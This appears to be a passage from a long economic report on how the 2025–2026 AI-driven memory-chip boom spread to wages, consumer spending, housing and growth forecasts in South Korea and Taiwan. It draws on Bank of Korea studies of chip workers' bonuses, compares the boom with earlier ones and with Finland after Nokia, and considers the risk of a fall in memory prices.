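| Average, without bonuses or overtime | 52,100 | 3.21% |
| Average, with bonuses and overtime | | 4.54% |

Median pay rose faster than in any year since the series began in 2020. Prices rose by about 1.9%, so the real gain was roughly 1.4%, far less than GDP growth of about 14%.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from chips. Taiwan's minimum wage rose by about 3% in January, close to the rise in the median, and a DGBAS official credited both minimum-wage increases and employers' willingness to raise pay. If the boom tightened the labour market, it would have made employers more willing to raise pay, so chips may have helped.

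Taiwanese newspapers also often cite the share of employees who earn less than the average, which was 69.97% for January to September, a record for those months. This shows that high earners pull the average up, but not that anyone else's pay fell. If nine workers earn NT$40,000 and the tenth gets a raise from NT$60,000 to NT$100,000, the same nine are below average before and after. Among full-time Taiwanese employees the share has fallen for two years running, but it is calculated from regular pay, and chip workers receive much of their gain as bonuses.

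Pay differs widely between industries even before bonuses. In the first quarter of 2026, makers of electronic components paid an average of NT$57,710 a month, while hotels and restaurants paid NT$34,524. The lawmaker Lee Kun-cheng (李坤城) said real pay had fallen in hotels, restaurants and health care, and among people in their forties, according to 三立新聞網's *近68%受雇者薪水低於平均！李坤城揭中產薪資停滯 籲公布實質購買力* (2026). The head of DGBAS agreed to look into publishing the change in real pay for people at each level of earnings, which would show the pattern far better than averages do.

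South Korea's pay rises owe much more to the boom. Average pay rose by 3.4% in the first quarter of 2026, and *BOK Warns Big Bonuses at Samsung, SK Hynix Could Drive Up Inflation* (Choi, 2026) attributes 1.3 points of that to bonuses in the IT industry. Without those bonuses, pay would have risen by 2.1%, about as fast as prices, which rose by 2.0 to 2.2% a year. By that measure, workers outside the IT industry gained almost nothing in real terms during a quarter when national income grew by 13.2%.

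### Have the bonuses raised pay elsewhere?

The BOK warned in June that large bonuses could cause inflation by raising pay outside the chip industry. It said that chip workers' extra spending can push up pay in nearby shops and restaurants, and that workers in other industries compare their pay with that at Samsung and SK hynix and ask for more in wage talks.

The bank compared past periods to see which sizes of bonus had been followed by higher prices. When more firms paid bonuses as large as those of the top tenth, consumer prices were 0.05 percentage points higher five months later. When more firms paid mid-sized bonuses, prices hardly changed. The bank interprets this to mean that the concentration of bonuses matters more than their total.

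An extra 0.05 percentage points would add only 1,500 won, about a dollar, to a household's monthly bill of 3 million won. But the estimate is based on past bonuses, and the bank expects the contribution of IT bonuses to pay growth in early 2027 to exceed 99% of the values recorded since 2012. It says the effect on prices could be larger than its estimate.

The pay growth the BOK described had not appeared by the first quarter of 2026. Special pay, which is mostly bonuses, rose 60.6% in the IT industry and 2.1% everywhere else. The bank thinks small firms and the self-employed have little room to raise wages because high oil prices have cut their profits.

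Later figures are consistent with this. Personal services, such as meals out and haircuts, cost 3.5% more in July than a year earlier, while overall inflation was 2.8%. Higher wages could explain the difference, but restaurants cut 137,000 jobs in the year to October, which they would not do if rising demand for staff were pushing up pay. Yoo Deok-hyun, who owns a restaurant in Seoul, told The Korea Times that his ingredients cost 10 to 20% more than a year before, his sales were down 20 to 30%, and he now has two fewer employees. In his case, the pressure on prices comes from food costs rather than competition with chip makers for staff.

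The harder test will come in 2027. If the bonuses are paid in January and February, the BOK's five-month delay means any effect on prices would come in June or July, after many firms have begun their annual wage talks. If regular pay outside the IT industry has risen well above inflation by then, that would be the first sign that chip workers' bonuses were raising other workers' wages.

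## Card and housing data from towns with chip plants

Most people who receive Samsung's and SK hynix's bonuses live in a few towns south of Seoul or in Cheongju, a city further south. If they spend much of the money nearby, sales there should grow faster than elsewhere. The BOK tested this in a note of 31 August 2026, *반도체 수혜 지역의 소비는 어떻게 될까* (roughly, "What will happen to spending in the areas that gain from chips?"), which is the closest thing to an experiment on the boom's spillover.

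### How the BOK compared the towns

The Bank of Korea looked at card spending in five areas. Samsung has plants in Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek and the Giheung district of Yongin, while SK hynix has its headquarters in Icheon and a large plant in Cheongju's Heungdeok district, according to 박 (2026), *삼전·하이닉스 성과급 효과 봤더니…동탄 집 사고 테슬라 샀다*. The bank ranked areas by exposure, the share of adults who work in the chip industry, which was 6.8% in Icheon, 4.6% in Hwaseong and 3.6% in Heungdeok, according to mt.co.kr's *'Semiconductor Performance Bonuses' Open Wallets… Hwaseong, Icheon, Cheongju Consumption Surges*.

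The method compares changes instead of levels. Suppose card spending rises from 100 to 107 in a chip town and from 100 to 103 in towns with few chip workers. The difference of 4 percentage points is the estimated effect of the bonuses. Anything that affects all the towns equally, such as inflation, cancels out.

This comparison works only if the towns would have followed the same trend without the bonuses, and there are reasons to doubt that. Hwaseong, for example, has been adding many new flats, and new residents raise the town's card spending even without bonuses.

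Chip workers' bonuses arrive at the start of the year, which helps separate their effect on spending from that of new flats, since new flats would not make spending rise and fall with the bonus calendar. After the 2025 payments, spending in the three most exposed areas moved up to 1.6% ahead of areas without chip workers. The lead narrowed in the second half of 2025, then widened again in 2026 after SK hynix paid its staff a record bonus of 29.64 months' base pay, reaching 3.7% in June.

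Other things changed at about the same times. The second round of consumption coupons in autumn 2025 excluded the richest tenth of the population, which must include many chip workers. That by itself would have narrowed the lead. Share price gains before the sharp fall that began in mid-June 2026 may have widened it, if chip workers hold more shares than their neighbours. Neither explains why the lead first appeared in early 2025, so the bonuses probably account for most of it.

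### How much of the bonuses people spent

The BOK estimates that the chip areas spent 1.1 trillion won more from February 2025 to June 2026 than they would have without the boom. That is about 0.8 trillion won a year, or 2% of the 41.3 trillion won increase in South Korean private consumption in 2025. If the pattern continues, the extra spending will total 1.7 trillion won by the end of 2026.

The bank divided this extra consumption by after-tax bonuses to get the share spent, which was 27% for 2025 and 21% for 2026. In 2026 the two companies paid 4.4 trillion won in after-tax bonuses that workers could turn into cash at once, and 21% of that is 0.92 trillion won of extra consumption. Subtracting this from 1.7 trillion won leaves about 0.78 trillion won for 2025.

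That split looks wrong. The lead was never above 1.6% in 2025, so extra spending in the chip areas can hardly have been almost as high that year as in 2026. The BOK estimates that the extra spending raised GDP by 0.01% in 2025 and 0.03% in 2026. A split of about 0.5 trillion won in 2025 and 1.2 trillion in 2026 would fit the lead and the GDP estimates better, but 1.2 trillion is 27% of 4.4 trillion, not 21%.

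The most likely explanation is that the bank divided by a larger sum than 4.4 trillion won. SK hynix holds back a fifth of each bonus for later years, and this deferred pay would not count as immediate cash. Dividing 1.2 trillion by 21% gives total after-tax bonuses of 5.7 trillion won. With either total, the extra spending in 2026 was between a fifth and just over a quarter of the cash workers received.

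The share of the bonuses that goes to extra spending is lower before tax. 이데일리's *삼전닉스맨 1.7조 지갑 연다…'동탄 집' 이천 vs '쇼핑' 청주* (2026) put the bonuses for the two years at about 10 trillion won, so the 1.7 trillion won of extra spending is about 17% of them.

These shares also include some spending by people who received no bonus. When a café owner in Icheon earns more from engineers and buys a new car, her purchase also raises the town's card spending. Such purchases are true spillover, but they mean that the engineers themselves spent less than 21%.

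The BOK wrote that the chip boom already has a significant positive effect on consumption in South Korea, as 한 (2026) reported in *한은 "반도체 성과급 받아 동탄에 집 사고 테슬라 탄다"*. KDI's estimate for 2026 is close to zero. The two hardly conflict, because the effect is clear in Icheon but too small to notice in the national accounts. An extra 0.9 to 1.2 trillion won is less than 0.1% of the roughly 1,300 trillion won that South Korean households spend each year.

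### Why the October estimate was only 11%

The BOK expects much larger bonuses to raise GDP in 2027 by 0.08 to 0.12% compared with an economy without the boom. Because bonuses already raised GDP by 0.03% in 2026, they would add 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points to growth in 2027. The top of each range assumes that workers still spend 21% of their bonuses, and the bottom assumes that they spend a smaller share.

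The bank's October estimate that workers would spend only 11% of their bonuses may be low because it counts bonuses before tax. If so, workers would spend about 6.6 trillion of the 60 trillion won in bonuses expected for 2027. That is 0.5% of a year's consumption, but the bank expected bonuses to add at most 0.15 points to consumption growth that year.

Applying the 11% to the increase in cash bonuses fits better. In the August note, these bonuses rise by 17.5 trillion won, from 4.4 trillion to 21.9 trillion. Eleven percent of that increase is 1.9 trillion won, or about 0.15% of consumption, which matches the October forecast. Adding the 2026 figure of 0.9 to 1.2 trillion won brings total extra spending to about 3 trillion, or roughly 14% of the 21.9 trillion. The cautious case in August implies the same share, since 0.08 is two-thirds of 0.12 and two-thirds of 21% is 14%.

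| | After-tax cash bonuses, trillion won | Share spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | not published | 27% |
| 2026 | 4.4 | 21% |
| 2027, cautious case | 21.9 | about 14% |

Households spend a smaller share of their bonuses as the bonuses grow. A Bank of Korea official said this is because spending can't keep up when bonuses grow so fast. For example, a family that has just bought a car usually won't buy another with its next bonus, even if that bonus is five times larger.

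New jobs would raise consumption more than higher pay for existing workers. The BOK looked at past pay rises in shipbuilding, steel, cars and chemicals and found that spending rose more when the extra pay came from hiring, 홍 reported. A hundred new workers earning 50 million won each have to spend on rent and groceries, while a hundred already well-paid engineers can save an extra 50 million won each.

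### Cars, watches and sofas

Spending on restaurant meals rose briefly just after the bonuses arrived. Workers then spent more on cars, appliances and furniture, and at department stores. The BOK found no clear change at supermarkets and convenience stores, or in spending on health and education.

The pattern is clearest in imported cars. Average monthly Tesla deliveries in the chip areas were 105.6% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 77.2% nationally. *연봉 29배 아니었다고?* (김, 2026) reports that buyers in Icheon registered 121 new imported cars in February, the month of the big bonus. That was up 108%, compared with 34.6% nationally. At the national growth rate, Icheon would have had about 78 registrations, or about 43 fewer.

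Department stores near the plants did well too. 中财网's *买房买豪车买表！“10个人里9个来自半导体公司” 三星海力士员工疯狂扫货* (2026) relays sales figures for May 2026 from the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. Sales were 30% higher than a year earlier at Lotte's store in Dongtan, a new town in Hwaseong, and 44.7% higher at Hyundai's store in nearby Pangyo. At one Shinsegae store, jewellery sales rose by 120%. The newspaper was looking for busy shops, so these figures are weak evidence about average ones.

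Such purchases create few jobs in South Korea. Most of the price of an imported Tesla goes abroad, and the rest covers delivery, sales staff and tax. An extra 1 trillion won spent on services would support about 9,500 jobs, compared with 4,700 for goods made in South Korea and far fewer for imports. This partly explains why restaurants could cut jobs while chip towns were spending more. The BOK notes that spending spread to services after pay rose in the manufacturing boom of the 2010s, but this has not happened yet in the current boom.

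### Icheon bought homes and Cheongju went shopping

Bonuses raised spending more in Cheongju than in Icheon, although Icheon has almost twice the share of chip workers. The BOK's explanation is that Icheon's workers put more of the money into property. Icheon is close enough to the new towns south of Seoul for workers to buy there, and 김 (2026) reported in *반도체로 번 돈, 결국 다 집으로* how many purchases its residents made:

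| Purchases by Icheon residents in | February–July 2025 | February–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dongtan | 69 | 158 |
| Yongin | 95 | 121 |
| Suwon | 40 | 76 |
| Seongnam | 38 | 53 |
| Total | 242 | 408 |

In Dongtan, 45 of the purchases came in February 2026, the month of the SK hynix bonus, up from 12 a year earlier. Heungdeok's residents hardly increased their purchases around Seoul and kept buying in and near Cheongju.

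Buying an existing flat mostly transfers money and adds little to GDP. If an engineer pays 1 billion won for a ten-year-old flat, the seller may use the money to buy another flat or pay off a loan. Only the agent's fee, the moving service and perhaps some new furniture count as new output. The engineer may also have a larger mortgage, which leaves less to spend in later years.

Still, 166 extra purchases are too few to explain the whole difference between the two towns. If each buyer put in 300 million won of bonus money, the total would be about 50 billion won, less than a twentieth of the extra consumption in the five areas up to June. Purchases in Seoul and Icheon would add to this total. Another possible reason for the difference is that Cheongju is a much bigger city, where people can buy a watch or a refrigerator without leaving, while Icheon's residents can easily shop in Seoul.

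Cheongju's workers may also have turned to property later. By early September, apartment prices there had risen by the most in about two years and nine months, according to 이데일리's *지방인데 집값 10억 돌파…하닉 성과급에 ‘충격의 신고가’* (2026). Comparing two towns can suggest, but not establish, that house buying reduces other spending.

### House prices around the plants

House prices have moved much more than card spending. Apartment prices in Dongtan rose nearly 20% from the start of 2026 to mid-October, according to 이데일리's *성과급 7억5000만원까지?* (2026). By late October the rise was spreading to cheaper places nearby, such as Byeongjeom and Gunpo, as 이 (2026) reported in *삼성 대출에 성과급 기대까지…경기 남부 집값 불붙었다*.

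Much of this demand came from workers expecting money they had not yet received. Samsung offers its staff cheap home loans, and in a September report the BOK attributed rising prices in the "semiconductor belt" partly to bonuses and partly to the expected expansion of these loans, 홍 reported. Prices also rose because buyers across the Seoul region feared a shortage of homes and trouble in the rental market was pushing tenants to buy.

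A 20% rise adds 200 million won, about four years of average South Korean pay, to the price of a 1 billion won flat. A Dongtan teacher who already owns one has gained from the boom without working in chips, while a waiter who hoped to buy one now needs that much more money. Card data don't show these effects unless either of them changes what they buy.

### What a comparison of towns leaves out

The BOK compares spending in chip towns with spending in other towns, so its estimate leaves out any effect the boom has on the whole country. If higher dividends and public spending raised consumption by 1% everywhere, and bonuses raised it by another 3% in chip towns, the comparison would show only the 3%. It would also miss a nationwide fall in spending caused by higher interest rates from the boom. The 0.03% of GDP is therefore an estimate of what bonuses did through local spending, and the full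 effect of the boom could be larger or smaller.

Many people who work in Hwaseong live in Suwon or Seoul. If they spend more at home, the comparison towns also get some chip money, and the chip towns' measured lead is too small. The lead is too large if residents of neighbouring towns have started shopping in Dongtan's department stores, because those sales have only moved from one town to another.

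Online shopping creates a similar problem because a card company can record a purchase by the shop's address or the cardholder's. If it uses the shop's address, an Icheon engineer's online order may count as spending in Seoul. Using the cardholder's address keeps the order in Icheon, whether or not the money reached a local business. Card data may also miss some of the largest purchases, since people often pay for cars with loans or bank transfers.

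### Hsinchu, Tainan and Kaohsiung

Taiwan seems to have no equivalent of the BOK's study, although its chip industry is just as concentrated. The science parks of southern Taiwan employed 98,513 people in 2025, according to Breeze in Busan's *Taiwan’s AI Boom Is Surging, but Wealth Follows a Different Map* (2026). Tainan's park employed 77,216 of them and sold NT$2.86 trillion of goods. Most of the others worked in Kaohsiung. Tainan has about 1.85 million people, so the park's staff equal nearly 5% of the city's adults. That is close to Hwaseong's exposure, though not all of the park's workers make chips or live in Tainan.

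The Tainan park had leased out 99.2% of its industrial land, and the authorities released part of the next phase early so that companies could start building. This is stronger evidence of pressure on land than national statistics provide, but it doesn't show that a machine maker in Tainan lost a site to a chip supplier, because science parks reserve their land for technology firms.

Taiwan's house prices have followed a different pattern from South Korea's. New homes in Hsinchu were at record prices in early 2026, but sales across Taiwan were falling and buyers expected smaller price rises. Property loans fell from 37.61% of bank lending in June 2024 to 34.44%. Taiwan's central bank had limited borrowing against second homes for several years, and in September 2026 it raised the limit from 60% to 70% of a home's value. Unlike Samsung's loans in South Korea, Taiwan's tight credit may have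 kept chip money out of housing.

Taiwan's income figures are national, so they can't show whether incomes in Hsinchu or Tainan have grown faster than elsewhere. The median household had NT$1.018 million of disposable income in 2025 and the average household NT$1.21 million. The richest fifth had 6.17 times as much as the poorest fifth, barely up from 6.14 times in 2024.

TSMC's bonuses for 2025 rose by about NT$65 billion. If workers spent 11 to 21% of the increase, as in South Korea, consumption would rise by roughly NT$7 to 14 billion, or about 0.1% of Taiwan's total. That is similar to the effect in South Korea, though tax would reduce it.

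The BOK's Icheon test would be harder to run in Tainan. TSMC pays about half of its bonus in quarterly instalments and the rest the following summer, so there is no single month after which spending should jump.

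## Earlier chip booms and the forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The Bank of Korea attributes the weak spillover in 2026 to delay, and its researcher Choi I-seul repeated this view in November, 홍 reported.

How late the boom's gains are in reaching the rest of the economy depends on when the boom began. The Financial News' *How long will the semiconductor boom last?* (2026) reports that the Bank of Korea dates it from March 2023, nearly four years ago. By the first half of 2026, sales at Samsung and SK hynix had risen to 3.2 times their level of three years earlier, but their staff had grown only from 156,000 to 165,000. Measured from 2023, new jobs are overdue. But national income only jumped in early 2026, so households have had less than a year to respond.

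### South Korea's last two booms

South Korea's chip exports doubled from $62 billion in 2016 to $127 billion in 2018. The table covers that boom, the next one and the slumps after them, using official statistics. Later revisions have changed some of the growth rates slightly.

| South Korea | Chip exports | Equipment investment | Private consumption | Change in workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $98 billion | +17% | +2.8% | +316,000 |
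| 2018 | $127 billion | −2% | +3.2% | +97,000 |
| 2019 | $94 billion | −7% | +2.1% | +301,000 |
| 2021 | $128 billion | +9% | +3.6% | +369,000 |
| 2022 | $129 billion | −1% | +4.1% | +816,000 |
| 2023 | $99 billion | +1% | +1.8% | +327,000 |

Investment rose as soon as the first boom began. Companies bought far more equipment in 2017, some of it for new display factories, and cut back in 2018 while chip exports were still growing by 29%. Consumption growth took longer to peak, rising from 2.6% in 2016 to 3.2% in 2018, a year after exports took off.

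The BOK now expects a similar lag of about a year. But chips were not the only reason consumer spending grew in 2018. The government raised the minimum wage by 16.4% that January, then increased the basic pension and introduced a child allowance in September. All three measures gave money to people who tend to spend it.

The chip boom did not visibly raise employment, which grew by only 97,000 in 2018, the smallest gain since 2009. Manufacturers cut 56,000 workers that year. The BOK found that chip makers hired more after a delay, but the industry was too small for this to show in the national total.

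South Korea's export income came under pressure even before chip sales peaked and the boom ended. Jang reported in *March Export Volume Rises 10.6%* that the country's terms of trade had worsened for 28 months in a row by March 2020, so the decline began around December 2017. In March 2020, South Korea exported 15.2% more electronics by volume than a year earlier, but export prices were falling faster than import prices. Households had little time to benefit from the boom before the terms of trade worsened.

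The 2021–2022 boom is a poor guide to how quickly chip growth reaches the rest of the economy, because the pandemic drove both spending and hiring. South Koreans went back to restaurants in 2022 and employers added 816,000 workers, the most since 2000, regardless of the chip market. The clearest delayed effect of that boom was the swing in tax revenue between 2022 and 2023.

### Taiwan in 2021

Taiwan's exports grew by 29% in 2021, when global demand for chips and laptops was high, and its economy grew by about 6.6%. Household consumption fell slightly because the government closed restaurants and cinemas for part of the year to contain a Covid-19 outbreak.

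Consumption in Taiwan then grew by about 8% in 2023, while exports fell by nearly 10% and GDP rose by little more than 1%. Most of the surge in consumption came from people going out and travelling again, so the timing alone does not show that chip money reached shops two years late.

The evidence on pay is clearer. Regular wages only roughly kept up with prices from 2021 to 2023, so the boom did not bring most employees a delayed raise in real terms. Some of the money did reach people through the 2023 cash payment, because the surplus that funded it included tax on companies' 2021 profits.

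### Finland after Nokia

Finland's experience with Nokia, once the world's largest maker of mobile phones, shows what a country can lose if a boom fades before it spreads. Nokia accounted for about 4% of Finland's GDP in 2000 and roughly a fifth of its exports. It did about 30% of the country's research and development, and in some years paid as much as 23% of its corporate tax.

Nokia lost its market for phones after Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. It agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft in 2013, and Microsoft soon cut most of the Finnish jobs it had taken on. Finland's GDP fell by about 8% in the global recession of 2009, shrank again in 2012, 2013 and 2014, and did not pass its 2008 level until about 2017. Unemployment rose from 6.4% in 2008 to 9.4% in 2015.

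Nokia caused only part of this. Demand for paper, another big Finnish export, was falling, and trade with Russia collapsed after 2014. Finland also uses the euro, so its currency, unlike South Korea's, could not weaken to help other exporters.

In other ways South Korea is more exposed. Electronics makes up about a fifth of its GDP, five times Nokia's share of Finland's, although much of that reflects memory prices and could disappear without any factories closing. The government's 2027 budget relies heavily on tax from two companies.

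Memory slumps have also been temporary, unlike Nokia's decline. South Korea's chip exports fell to $99 billion in 2023 and reached $142 billion a year later. South Korea would repeat Finland's experience only if Samsung and SK hynix lost their customers to a rival, most likely a Chinese one.

The end of a boom can spread the know-how built up during it, as Nokia's decline did in Finland. From 2011 the company gave laid-off staff training and grants of up to €25,000 each to start businesses, and they founded about 400 there. Those engineers had little reason to leave while Nokia was doing well. The new firms were far too small to replace what Finland had lost.

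### The BOK's October analysis, route by route

On 22 October the BOK estimated how chip money would reach South Korean households in 2027. 홍 gave the figures:

| Route | Money involved | Effect on 2027 consumption growth |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses at Samsung and SK hynix | 60 trillion won before tax | +0.1 to 0.15 points |
| Government transfers to households | about 20 trillion won more | +0.2 to 0.25 points |
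| Dividends from the two companies | 11 trillion won to households | no estimate |
| Stronger won | 0.35% more purchasing power for each 10% fall in the dollar | no estimate |

**Transfers.** The largest effect comes from higher government payments to pensioners, families with children and people on basic income support. An effect of 0.2 to 0.25 points on annual consumption of around 1,300 trillion won is 2.6 to 3.3 trillion won, or 13 to 16% of the extra transfers. This assumption is cautious compared with about 20% for the 2025 coupons. As with the Future Fund, only payments that the government would not have made without the boom count as spillover.

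**Bonuses.** After tax and saving, three times as much money has roughly half the effect. Kwak Beop-jun, who leads the BOK's team on business conditions, expects workers to save most of their bonuses and spend some of the savings later. If he is right, part of the effect will fall outside 2027.

Samsung and SK hynix plan to pay much more in dividends from the fourth quarter of 2026. If households spent 11 to 21% of their dividends, the same share that chip workers spend of their bonuses, the 11 trillion won would raise consumption by 1.2 to 2.3 trillion won, or 0.1 to 0.2%. The actual increase would be smaller because shareholders already received some dividends before the boom. Share ownership has widened a little, so the BOK thinks the gain may reach more people than in the past.

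A dollar cost more than 1,480 won at times in the first half of 2026 and about 1,350 in September, 8% below the first-half average. By the bank's rule, a drop of that size raises households' purchasing power by about 0.3%. Poorer households gain most because they spend a larger share of their income.

A stronger won also hurts exporters outside the chip industry. If the dollar lost 8% against its own currency, the machine-tool maker in the earlier example would earn about $5 per tool instead of $10. Taiwan did not have this currency squeeze. South Korea's rate rises and easing oil prices may have strengthened the won as much as chip exports did. Other manufacturers kept growing in the third quarter, so the harm has yet to show up in output.

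The BOK also listed three things that could hold back spending. The first is debt. Households' average debt ratio fell from 128.7% in 2021 to 112.6% in 2025, but among households that owe money it rose again in 2025, from 189.0% to 196.1%. Higher interest rates hurt these households, and JoongAng Ilbo, quoted by Xinhua, noted that the BOK had left room for one or two more increases in the first half of 2027.

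The second is housing. Far fewer new flats than usual are ready to move into, and fewer people are buying existing ones, so households buy less furniture and fewer appliances. Construction also employs many workers for each won of output, and they are earning less. The third is share prices. The BOK estimates that households' gains on shares turned into losses in the third quarter, and it saw spending fall at department stores and on leisure.

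The bank expects consumption growth to rise by 0.6 percentage points in 2027, to 2.4%. Bonuses and transfers account for 0.3 to 0.4 points of that rise. Dividends and the stronger won could account for the rest, but only if households spend much of what they gain and the three obstacles get no worse.

### Why forecasts for 2027 run from 2.9% to 4.2%

| Forecaster | South Korea's growth in 2027 |
|---|---|
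| JPMorgan | 4.2% |
| BOK | 4.1% |
| Citi | 4.1% |
| KDI | 3.9% |
| Morgan Stanley | 3.5% |
| Barclays | 3.4% |
| IMF | 3.3% |
| OECD | 3.1% |
| Nomura | 2.9% |

These forecasts, which Lee collected in early December, all assume that the chip industry keeps growing. The banks disagree mostly about what happens outside the industry. JPMorgan expects chip profits to pay for new plants, while company income and public spending support households. Barclays also expects technology firms to produce more, but doubts that this will create many jobs elsewhere or lift household spending.

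Nomura is the most pessimistic about households. It expects consumption growth to slow to 1.5%, because share losses, higher interest rates and a weaker job market will outweigh the government's spending. But the BOK expects hiring to improve in 2027. If restaurants keep cutting staff, Nomura's assumption of a weaker job market will look more plausible.

Consumption explains only about a third of the 1.2-point gap between the BOK and Nomura growth forecasts, less than the argument implies. It makes up a little under half of South Korea's real GDP, so a 0.9-point difference in consumption growth accounts for about 0.4 points of GDP growth. The other 0.8 points must come from exports, investment, public spending or the weight each forecaster gives to chips.

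IT manufacturing's share of nominal GDP rose from 9% in 2025 to 16.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *성장률 3.3%로 끌어올린 반도체…한은 "내년 상반기까지 호황"* (임 and 이, 2026). If the industry's output grew by 10%, it would add 0.9 percentage points to GDP growth at the old share and 1.6 at the new one. A forecaster could therefore raise the 2027 growth forecast by 0.7 points without expecting any more jobs or consumer spending.

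Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from 3.0% to 3.5% after seeing more spillover than it expected. Yang Jun-seok, an economist at the Catholic University of Korea, says the boom has to bring investment in related industries such as construction, and that nobody knows when it will.

KDI combines a near-zero estimate for 2026 with a fairly strong forecast. KDI (2026) expects growth of 3.8% in 2026 and 3.9% in 2027, although it sees export growth slowing from 10.3% to 8.1%. The Korea Times' *Chip upcycle, easing oil-related pressures to boost consumption in 2027* (2026) reports that the institute expects stronger consumption because chip income will spread and the damage from expensive oil will fade. The fading oil damage would help consumption even if chip income did not spread. Better retail sales in early 2027 would therefore confirm the BOK's view only if they were stronger in the places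 and among the people that chip money reaches.

KDI advises the government against more short-term stimulus. It would rather see higher productivity outside chips and better jobs and pay, because it worries that household spending will come to rise and fall with the chip industry.

DGBAS forecasts that Taiwan's economy will grow 6.51% in 2027, up from the 6.04% it expected in August. According to EconoTimes, the agency says that demand for AI infrastructure still exceeds supply and that long-term contracts are encouraging makers of chips, circuit-board materials and equipment to expand. Most of these firms are part of the AI hardware industry, so their growth is little evidence that the boom is reaching businesses such as machine-tool makers or restaurants. DGBAS lists wider American export controls on AI and local opposition to data centres as risks.

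### How the forecasts of this boom have fared

Forecasters have underestimated this boom again and again. The table shows what the BOK expected at each date:

| Date of BOK forecast | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| February 2026 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| May 2026 | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| August 2026 | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 3.9% | 4.1% |

The first two rows come from Asia Economy's *Continued Recovery in Consumption and Easing Construction Slump* (2025) and The Financial News' *BOK Says Semiconductor Sector Is Strong; Raises This Year’s Growth Outlook* (2026). The May figure for 2026 is from The Korea Times' *BOK lifts 2026 growth forecast to 2.6% from 2%* (2026). Even the bank's range was too narrow, because its optimistic chip scenario in August implied growth of 3.5% in 2027 and its central forecast three months later was 4.1%.

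Taiwan's forecasters did worse. In December 2025 Taiwan's central bank (2025) expected the economy to grow by 3.67% in 2026, little more than a quarter of the 13.28% that DGBAS now expects. The bank had just raised its 2025 forecast from 4.55% to 7.31%, which was also too low.

The BOK has also kept changing its forecast of when the boom might end. In November 2025 its deputy governor Lee Ji-ho said that chip upturns usually last about two years and that he was unsure whether this one would reach 2027, according to Deep News' *Bank of Korea Forecasts Semiconductor Boom to Last* (2025). By April 2026 the bank expected the boom to continue at least through the first half of 2027, according to The Financial News' *How Long Will the Unprecedented Semiconductor Boom Last?* (2026). In November it expected chip prices and profits to stay high throughout 2027.

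The next surprise may not also be pleasant. The BOK's forecast for 2023 growth began at 2.5% in February 2022 and fell with every change, ending at 1.4%. Forecasters tend to lag behind chip cycles in both directions, and to be furthest behind when the cycle turns.

The old forecasts are useful for another reason. They are a rough record of what economists expected of 2026 before most of the windfall arrived:

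| South Korea in 2026 | KDI's forecast, November 2025 | Forecast, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 1.8% | 3.8% (KDI) |
| Private consumption growth | 1.6% | 1.8% (BOK) |

South Korea's growth will be about 2 points higher than KDI (2025) expected, but its consumption growth will be only 0.2 points higher. This fits KDI's finding that the boom has barely raised consumption so far. The comparison doesn't isolate the boom's effect, though, because KDI had also expected oil prices and interest rates to fall, and they rose instead. Without the boom, consumption might have fallen short of the forecast.

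The BOK's consumption forecasts have also been less reliable than its growth forecasts. In November it raised its growth forecast for 2026 but cut its consumption forecast. Because the bank has underestimated the chip boom and overestimated consumer spending, its 4.1% growth forecast deserves more confidence than its 2.4% consumption forecast.

### What a fall in memory prices would do

The BOK published a bad case alongside its November forecast. It assumes that AI companies delay investment, that borrowing becomes harder, and that Chinese firms produce much more memory, all at once. The figures are from 홍 (2026), in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러*:

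| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory prices compared with the central forecast | −15% | −51% |
| GDP growth, central forecast | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| GDP growth, bad case | 3.4% | 2.1% |

The price falls are measured against the bank's central forecast for each year, not against the previous year's prices. By 2028 the economy would be about 1.5% smaller than in that forecast. Exports would still exceed $1 trillion in 2027 and be around $900 billion in 2028.

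Real GDP leaves out most of the damage from lower chip prices, just as it left out most of the gain from higher prices in 2026. South Korea exported $56.4 billion of chips in October. If two-thirds of that was memory, halving memory prices would cut export revenue by about $19 billion a month, or well over 300 trillion won a year. That is more than half of the BOK's 576 trillion won of excess value added. The loss would first reduce profits, bonuses and tax revenue.

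The bank's bad case is also not very extreme. Memory prices fell by 40 to 60% in past downturns, according to AMRO. The bad case for 2027, at 3.4%, is better than the bank's central forecast from three months earlier.

The BOK gives reasons why this boom could end differently from earlier ones. AI companies are building data centres for customers they expect to have, and the revenue may come later than planned if people use AI mainly for searches, summaries and translation. Some businesses are already switching to cheaper AI. Much of the construction relies on complicated borrowing, so trouble in financial markets can now directly reduce chip orders.

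Chinese competition has changed too. In the past, leading memory makers responded to the threat of new rivals by producing more, which kept prices down and discouraged entry. This time prices rose even as supply grew, and Chinese firms have been entering the market.

The bank, however, argues that the spread of AI is irreversible and will support demand for memory over the long term. That may well be true, but long-term growth does little to protect against a bad two years, since demand for memory also grew over the long term through every earlier slump.

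### Reliance on a few customers

Four memory products, including high-bandwidth memory and ordinary DRAM, accounted for about 77% of the increase in South Korea's total exports between 2023 and the year to June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). In October, chips made up almost half of the country's exports.

The buyers are just as concentrated, with five American companies accounting for 75% of the world's AI investment. If those five cut their spending by a fifth and nobody else spent more, the total would fall by 15%. South Korea's sales could fall by more, because memory prices drop when buyers use up their stocks before ordering again.

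The BOK warned in the same report that American investment decisions now affect South Korea through Taiwan. An accident or equipment shortage at Taiwanese factories could therefore delay South Korean sales even when demand is strong. The two countries also could not easily cushion each other in a slump, because Taiwan buys South Korean memory largely to fill American orders and would buy less as soon as those orders fell.

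## How far the results can be projected to other countries

People draw opposite lessons from Taiwan and South Korea. An optimist looks at Taiwan's 13% growth and expects AI to do something similar elsewhere. A pessimist looks at restaurants cutting staff in Seoul and concludes that if AI can't lift the rest of the economy there, it won't do so anywhere. Both rely on the same argument:

1. Taiwan and South Korea are the economies most exposed to AI.
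2. Exposure to AI has much the same effects in every country.
3. Other countries would divide the gains in roughly the same way.
4. The figures for 2023 to 2026 show what the boom did to these two economies.
5. So what happened there shows what AI-driven growth will do elsewhere.

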